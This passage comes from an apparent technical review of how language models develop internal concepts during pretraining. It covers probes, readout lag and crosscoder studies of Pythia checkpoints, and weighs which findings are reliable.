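The first two steps are averages over layers and are close enough to count as simultaneous. The last is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. So Concept Energy did not come before decodability here, but both came well before the change in behaviour.

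Some of that delay may come from the tests. The probe used Wikipedia sentences with misleading nouns between subject and verb, while the behavioural test used a different set of sentences. In the Wikipedia sentences, the last word before the verb was enough to predict the verb's number 85% of the time. The probe reached 93% after roughly 1,000 steps, so part of its early rise could reflect better use of that one word rather than knowledge of the subject.

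A model's behaviour can also move away from a concept that remains decodable. Pythia 410M's predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at step 256, then diverged from them as the model made better use of context. A probe could still read a token's frequency from the model's vectors for the rest of training.

### The readout has to learn as well

One reason behaviour can lag behind decodability is that the readout matrix is itself still changing. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) study this in *Learning to Read Out*. If a token's score is the product of a hidden state $h$ and its readout row $w$, the change in that score between two checkpoints is

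$$\Delta(h\cdot w) = \Delta h\cdot w + h\cdot\Delta w + \Delta h\cdot\Delta w$$

The output alone doesn't reveal whether the model learned something new about the sentence or only a better way to express it. To separate the two, He and colleagues trained probes on the final hidden states, and compared their accuracy with how often the model gave the right verb a higher score than the wrong one. The table shows three tasks in Pythia 6.9B:

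| Task | Probe, step 512 | Outputs, step 512 | Probe, step 2,000 | Outputs, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet" (are/is) | 93% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| "The judge by the street" (appears/appear) | 95% | 49% | 100% | 90% |
| "Katherine can't help" (herself/himself) | 63% | 48% | 85% | 90% |

At step 512, the hidden states already encoded the subject's number, while the outputs were at chance. The outputs had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in this comparison, so the delay may have lasted only a few hundred steps. For "herself" and "himself", probe accuracy and the outputs improved at nearly the same time.

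To find out how much of the gap was due to the readout, He and colleagues swapped it for the readout from another checkpoint. With a hidden state from step $t$ and a readout from step $s$, the preference for "are" over "is" is

$$m^{(t,s)} = h^{(t)}\cdot\big(w^{(s)}_{\text{are}} - w^{(s)}_{\text{is}}\big)$$

In the example at the start of this section, the hidden state (1, 0) has a preference of 0 under the early readout and 1 under the later one, although the state hasn't changed.

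The swaps didn't help with agreement at step 512. The best of the other intermediate readouts also scored 49% on the sentences about keys, so an immature readout can't fully explain the gap. The hidden states contained the subject's number, but they still had to change before it lay in a direction that any of these readouts used to choose between the verbs.

Ordinary next-token prediction gives more evidence of a lagging readout, but mainly in languages that Pythia rarely saw in training. Replacing Pythia 1B's step-256 readout with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.50 nats, and the same swap at step 512 lowered it by 0.15. Only 2.3% of the tokens in this test were English, the language of nearly all of Pythia's training text, so these results are weak evidence of a lag in English. On English alone, the best swap at step 256 lowered the loss by just 0.05 nats,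 and the step-1,000 readout raised it by 0.73.

Another result depends on how the readouts are aligned. Applying the final readout to Pythia 1B's step-1,000 hidden states raised agreement accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. Because the whole space may have rotated between the two checkpoints, He and colleagues also rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible. Accuracy then fell to 57%, so the gain depended on the final readout's orientation, not only on how its rows are arranged relative to one another. But a rotation fitted to the whole vocabulary might also misplace the one difference that matters for agreement, so it is unclear which test is fairer.

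A removal experiment gives clearer evidence that the model was using number by step 1,000. He and colleagues identified the eight directions in the final readout that contributed most to choosing the right verb, and removed them from the step-1,000 hidden states. This removed at most 1% of each state's length, yet accuracy with the model's own readout fell from 78% to 50%. They chose the directions on one half of the sentences and tested them on the other, but both halves used "are" and "is", so the directions may be specific to those two words rather than to number in general.

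### When does the readout change most?

He and colleagues tracked the readout with a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary of features shared by all checkpoints. They combined six measures of change, such as how far features rotate and how much their strength changes, into a score that is high only when several kinds of change happen at once. The score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600 (0.4–1.1% of training) in Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B.

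To test whether this could be due to chance, they shifted each of the six measures in time independently and recalculated the score. The peak was significant in all three Pythia models (p = 0.005, 0.005 and 0.04). In OLMo 2 7B, the score was highest between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but the peak was not significant (p = 0.12). The evidence for a distinct period of reorganisation therefore comes from a single model family, whose models were trained on the same data in the same order. The exact boundaries also depend partly on the choice to make every candidate window cover about a threefold range of steps. Simpler measures of how far the readout moved, which don't use a dictionary, peaked slightly earlier, by step 256 or 512.

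The word categories described earlier show what the readout's rows were learning at this time. Across the 35 categories, such as nouns for animals, median probe accuracy in Pythia 160M rose from chance (0.499) to 0.874 by the end of training. From step 512 onwards, it exceeded that of a probe using only surface features such as a token's length and frequency.

Some of the final accuracy came from near-duplicates. For 37% of the category words in the test set, the training set contained a variant of the same word, such as "Dog" for "dog". When He and colleagues put all variants of a word in the same set, the final median fell to 0.841, and one category stayed at chance throughout. The early rise hardly changed, so the rows seem to have become organised by meaning and not just by spelling.

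### Speeding up the readout

If a slow readout delays what the outputs express, a faster one should shorten the delay. He and colleagues tested this by training 31-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data. The models started from the same weights and saw the text in the same order, but the readout's learning rate was a quarter of the normal value, normal, or four times as high:

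| Readout learning rate | Median step at which features peak | Gap between probe and outputs closes by | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 × normal | 128 | step 2,048 | 3.41 nats |
| Normal | 64 | step 1,024 | 3.38 nats |
| 4 × normal | 32 | step 1,024 | 3.37 nats |

After 0.27 billion tokens, the fastest model's loss was 1.20 nats lower than the normal model's, but the difference had almost disappeared by the end. A short trial run could therefore make one training method look much better than another just because its readout learns faster. A fourth model, whose learning rate warm-up was half as long as usual, developed its features at the same times as the normal one.

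This is the best evidence that how fast the readout learns affects when information appears in the outputs, because the researchers changed that speed directly. But they ran each setting only once and stopped while the learning rate was still near its peak. The readout also makes up about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia 1B. The probe predicted how common the next token would be, not the number of the subject, so the experiment doesn't show that a faster-learning readout would make agreement appear earlier. Raising the readout's learning rate also changes the hidden states, because the gradients that train the other layers pass through the readout.

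In some tasks, a probe still outperforms the model's outputs at the end of training. For the fully trained Pythia 6.9B, a probe could identify the subject's number every time in phrases like "The author that admires the senators", but the model preferred the right verb to follow in only 75% of cases. On questions such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?", the probe was also nearly perfect, while the outputs were right 63% of the time. This second result is harder to interpret because the probe already scored 86% before the model was trained. The probe could probably recognise the individual numbers and learn their order from its own training examples, without the model having compared them.

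## Can developing concepts be found without labels chosen in advance?

A probe for subject number can only find subject number. If a model also grouped nouns formed from verbs, such as "reaction" and "performance", no probe would reveal it until someone labelled those nouns. Measures of variation, regularity and disentanglement need labels too. Effective rank doesn't, but it doesn't show what the directions mean. Dictionary methods extract recurring patterns from the vectors without labels, and researchers describe the patterns afterwards.

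Finding concepts without labels still requires an assumption, since Locatello and colleagues proved that data alone can't identify the true factors. The assumption here is sparsity, meaning that a model represents many concepts but only a few of them apply to any one token.

### One dictionary per checkpoint

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a vector $z$ from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, $z \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$. Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is its activation. The vector for "keys" might be 3 times a direction for plural nouns plus 2 times a direction for household objects. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty that keeps most activations at zero on any given token. To interpret a feature, researchers read the passages where it is most active.

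Fitting a separate autoencoder to each checkpoint produces features that are hard to match across checkpoints. Their order is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one autoencoder need not correspond to feature 12 in the next. The model's own directions also change between checkpoints, and even two autoencoders fitted to the same vectors find partly different features.

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to keep features aligned across checkpoints by initializing each autoencoder from the previous checkpoint's autoencoder. In Pythia 410M, features for single tokens, such as "century", existed from the start, as expected from the random embeddings, while features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually.

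To measure how far a feature had formed, the researchers took the passages that activated it most at the end of training and tracked how similar their vectors were to one another at earlier checkpoints, compared with random passages. Choosing the passages at the end favours late checkpoints, so rising similarity is weak evidence by itself. The contrast between token and concept features is more informative, because the researchers chose passages the same way for both. Some features also kept their number but changed their meaning during training, so the same number can refer to different concepts at different checkpoints.

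### One dictionary for all checkpoints

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a way to avoid matching altogether. A crosscoder reads the vectors for the same token from several layers or models at once and computes a single set of activations for all of them. For checkpoints $c$ of one model,

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c E^c z^c + b\Big), \qquad \hat z^c = b^c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^c$$

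where $E^c$ is the encoder for checkpoint $c$ and $\hat z^c$ is the rebuilt vector. The activations $f_i$ are shared, but each checkpoint has its own decoder vector $d_i^c$ for every feature. A feature therefore counts as the same if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction changes. He and colleagues' crosscoder for readout rows works on the same principle.

The standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \lVert z^c - \hat z^c\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_c\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i^c\rVert$$

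where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Long decoder vectors cost more, so if a feature doesn't help to rebuild a checkpoint's vectors, its decoder vector there shrinks towards zero. Suppose the decoder vectors for one feature are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3) at three checkpoints. Their lengths, called decoder norms, are 0, 1 and 3. The feature is absent at first, then appears, and finally strengthens while turning by 90 degrees.

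### Which checkpoint depends on a feature?

A long decoder vector shows that a feature is prominent, but not that the model uses it. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) therefore measured how removing each feature affects subject–verb agreement. They fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to the middle layer of 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, BLOOM and the original OLMo.

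They chose checkpoints around large changes in agreement accuracy or in the vectors, and compared them in pairs and triplets. For Pythia, the checkpoints were at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Its accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion.

A feature's indirect effect is how much its removal shifts the model towards the wrong verb. If $m = \ln p(\text{wrong}) - \ln p(\text{correct})$, the effect is $m$ after removal minus $m$ before. Suppose that after "The octopi", a model gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" 0.3, so $m = -0.69$. If removing a feature makes both probabilities 0.45, $m$ rises to 0 and the effect is 0.69. The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total:

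$$\text{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'}|\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

If the effects at three checkpoints are 0, 0.69 and 0.23, the shares are 0, 0.75 and 0.25.

Removing thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. They checked the estimates by individually removing the ten most important features for each task. The rank correlation between relative indirect effect and the actual balance of effects between two checkpoints averaged 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo. For relative decoder norm, it averaged 0.79 and 0.84 respectively, so decoder norm is a useful but less reliable guide to when a feature matters.

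The shares don't show how large an effect is, and they can exaggerate small differences. Because Bayazit and colleagues set average effects below 0.1 to zero, a feature whose effect grew from 0.09 to 0.11 would appear to belong entirely to the later checkpoint.

### From particular tokens to grammatical classes

These are some of the features that mattered most for agreement in Pythia 1B, with their shares at three checkpoints:

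| Feature is active on | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features tended to respond to particular words or word endings, and later ones to grammatical classes. The features kept changing after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy had levelled off. OLMo showed a similar shift over a longer period.

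The shift is a tendency among the most important features, with exceptions in both directions. Two of the features specific to Pythia's last checkpoint respond to line breaks rather than to an abstract grammatical class. When Bayazit and colleagues compared only the checkpoints at 1 and 4 billion tokens, one of the features specific to the earlier checkpoint already responded to regular plural nouns for groups of people.

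The multilingual results from BLOOM warrant more caution. Bayazit and colleagues report that features for single languages merged into features shared between languages, and that the ten most important features for different languages overlapped more by the end of training. They attribute this to shared grammar, especially among languages written in the Latin script. But their English and French lists share seven features specific to the last checkpoint. Two of these respond to punctuation or brackets, and the annotators couldn't describe the other five. Much of the late increase in overlap may therefore have little to do with grammar, although other features do cover relative pronouns in several languages.

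### When do features appear?

Three checkpoints are too few to show whether a feature appeared suddenly or gradually. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used 32 checkpoints each from Pythia 160M and 6.9B, including every public one before step 10,000. The largest crosscoder for Pythia 160M had 98,304 features, and the one for Pythia 6.9B had 32,768. Both used activations from a middle layer.

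Most features followed one of two paths. Some existed at initialisation, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens) and peaked at various later points, some rising abruptly and others gradually. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025), which used ordinary sparse autoencoders, reports clear thresholds in training time, while Xu and colleagues found mostly gradual formation. Ge and colleagues found both abrupt and gradual rises, which suggests that neither description fits every feature.

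Once a feature had formed, it usually lasted. Most of the later-forming features had a substantial decoder norm at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) are from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 and met that mark must have had a substantial norm at nearly all of those 21.

Ge and colleagues also report that features turned sharply around step 1,000, becoming almost perpendicular to their earlier directions. This is less convincing because the analysis includes features that had barely formed before then, and the direction of a near-zero decoder vector may be little more than noise. The evidence for slower rotation after step 1,000 doesn't have this problem.

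### Are later features more complex?

To test whether simple features come first, Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate 100 of the later-forming features for complexity, from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). More complex features tended to peak later, with a correlation of 0.31. With 100 features, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.12 to 0.48, and complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

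They also sorted features in Pythia 6.9B by fixed rules that don't depend on anyone's description. Previous-token features respond to the word before the current one, whatever the current one is. Induction features help continue a repeated sequence. If "Ada Lovelace" has already occurred, they are active on the next "Ada" and help predict "Lovelace". Context-sensitive features are active throughout passages of a certain kind.

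The 230 previous-token features arose mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while the 827 induction features and 822 context-sensitive features mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This is stronger evidence than the complexity ratings, but some of the late induction features may have replaced earlier ones. In Pythia 160M, Ge and colleagues found three features for long repeated passages, each present during a different part of training. From step 2,000 onwards, nearly every checkpoint had exactly one feature for this concept, but larger dictionaries divided its history among more features. They describe such splitting as rare and mostly limited to features that activate very often, but where it happens, a new feature need not represent a new concept.

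In sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with the subject, features for plural nouns appeared earlier in training than features that mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb. Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted the model's choice of verb, while removing random features had a much smaller effect. So crosscoders find at least some features that affect the model's behaviour. In a harder task, working out who received an object, keeping only the top features wasn't enough to restore performance.

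### Statistics first, features later?

The loss falls quickly before step 1,000, when few new features have formed. Ge and colleagues propose that the model first learns simple word statistics, and only then starts learning features. They compared Pythia's predictions with how often each token occurs overall and how often it follows each other token. Early in training, the predictions quickly moved closer to both sets of frequencies, and the loss approached the level a model would reach by predicting from these exact frequencies.

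They also measured how much the features interfere with one another. The dimensionality of feature $i$ at one checkpoint is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\bar d_i\cdot d_j)^2}$$

where $\bar d_i$ is $d_i$ scaled to length 1. Two perpendicular features have a dimensionality of 1 each. If they point the same way and have equal length, each has only 0.5. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, eventually reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia 160M. Ge and colleagues suggest that the features from initialisation were squeezed together to make room for new ones.

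The word statistics are good evidence that short-range patterns dominate early learning, but they don't rule out other learning at the same time. Wang and colleagues' probes for subject number in Pythia 410M improved fastest around step 300, well before most crosscoder features appear. A probe may detect a pattern that is too weak for the crosscoder to give it a feature. So it is safer to say that features become prominent around step 1,000 than that feature learning starts there.

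Ge and colleagues also compare the two phases to fitting and compression in the information bottleneck. That comparison is doubtful, because Conklin and colleagues found that the complexity of Pythia 6.9B was still growing late in training.

### When a new feature isn't new

The crosscoder loss can make a concept seem to appear later in training than it did. Suppose a concept adds a component of length 0.8 to the vectors at an early checkpoint and one of length 5 at a late checkpoint. If the feature is equally active whenever the concept is present, training sets the feature's length $x$ at each checkpoint to minimise $(a - x)^2 + \lambda x$, where $a$ is the true length. With $\lambda = 2$, the minimum is at $x = a - 1$, or at zero if $a$ is below 1. The feature therefore has a length of 4 at the late checkpoint and 0 at the early one, although the concept was present at both.

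Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this happens in practice. They compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training and found that most features that seemed exclusive to the chat model were artefacts. In some cases, other features already reconstructed the same concept in the original model. BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch instead of penalising decoder norms, largely fixed both problems.

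Bayazit and colleagues used the standard penalty, so some of their checkpoint-specific features may be artefacts of this kind. Ge and colleagues' penalty levels off for strong features but is steepest for weak ones, so it could also hide a concept in its early stages. To test for this, they trained linear probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. If the crosscoder had often hidden a concept, the probes should have done well even where the decoder norm was near zero. Instead, the probes tended to do worse where the norm was lower, with an average correlation of −0.87 between decoder norm and probe loss. The test used a crosscoder with 6,144 features, a sixteenth the size of their largest, so the result is less certain for the finer features in the larger dictionary.

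Decoder norms are also relative, because Ge and colleagues scaled the vectors at every checkpoint to the same average length. A feature can therefore seem to grow because something else has shrunk. They saw this in a GPT-2 model, where large position signals at the start of training made the early token features look weak.

### Different seeds, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders so that the pairs were as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. In Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features, 42% were shared, and when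 nine autoencoders were compared, about 35% of features still occurred in only one.

Larger dictionaries had less overlap. Autoencoders with the standard penalty were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest activations. This is a trade-off for crosscoders, because the penalty that seems to give more repeatable features also makes old concepts look new. Paulo and Belrose didn't test crosscoders, though, and sharing activations across checkpoints might make features more or less stable. Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder with three seeds, but they only averaged how well it fitted and didn't check whether the same features came back.

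A convincing description doesn't show that a feature is stable. One of Paulo and Belrose's features was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active, but the feature's similarity to its closest match in the other autoencoder was only 0.10. Descriptions based on a feature's strongest activations can also make it look more consistent than it is, because weaker activations may follow a different pattern. Bayazit and colleagues reduced one source of bias by hiding the relative indirect effects from annotators.

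Features specific to one checkpoint may be especially hard to describe. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, found that features exclusive to one of two models tended to be active more often and to mix several meanings. Features are also harder to describe at early checkpoints. In the comparison of Pythia at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, 8 of the 18 most important features had no clear description, compared with 4 of 24 in the later triplet.

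The crosscoders also leave out part of each vector. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's vectors with the crosscoders' reconstructions, the loss rose by 0.03 after 1 billion training tokens, 0.16 after 4 billion and 0.54 after 286 billion. The large final increase means that the dictionary misses a good deal of what the trained model uses. The smaller early increase doesn't prove a better fit because, as they point out, the early model's loss was already high, so it had less performance to lose.

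### Which findings hold up?

The change around step 1,000 is the most secure result because it doesn't depend on any single feature. Ge and colleagues found the same pattern in two more Pythia 160M models with different starting weights, in GPT-2, with a different text collection, and with only 16 checkpoints. In Pythia, it also happens close to when Rivière and Trott found that the vectors began to reflect word meaning in context. But BLOOM and OLMo 2 lack the early checkpoints needed to test for it, so the change may not happen at the same point, or as sharply, in other model families.

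The evidence that features shift from single tokens towards broader patterns is also fairly strong. Xu and colleagues found this shift with separate autoencoders, Bayazit and colleagues by removing features, and Ge and colleagues with fixed rules. Conklin used entropy measures, which use no dictionary, and also found that vectors become organised by token first and by context later.

The history of an individual feature is much less reliable. The checkpoint where a feature such as "nouns formed from verbs" seems to first appear could change with the crosscoder's seed, dictionary size or penalty. To check this, researchers could fit several crosscoders to the same checkpoints with different seeds, keep only the features that recur, and train a probe for each one at the checkpoints where it seems to be absent.
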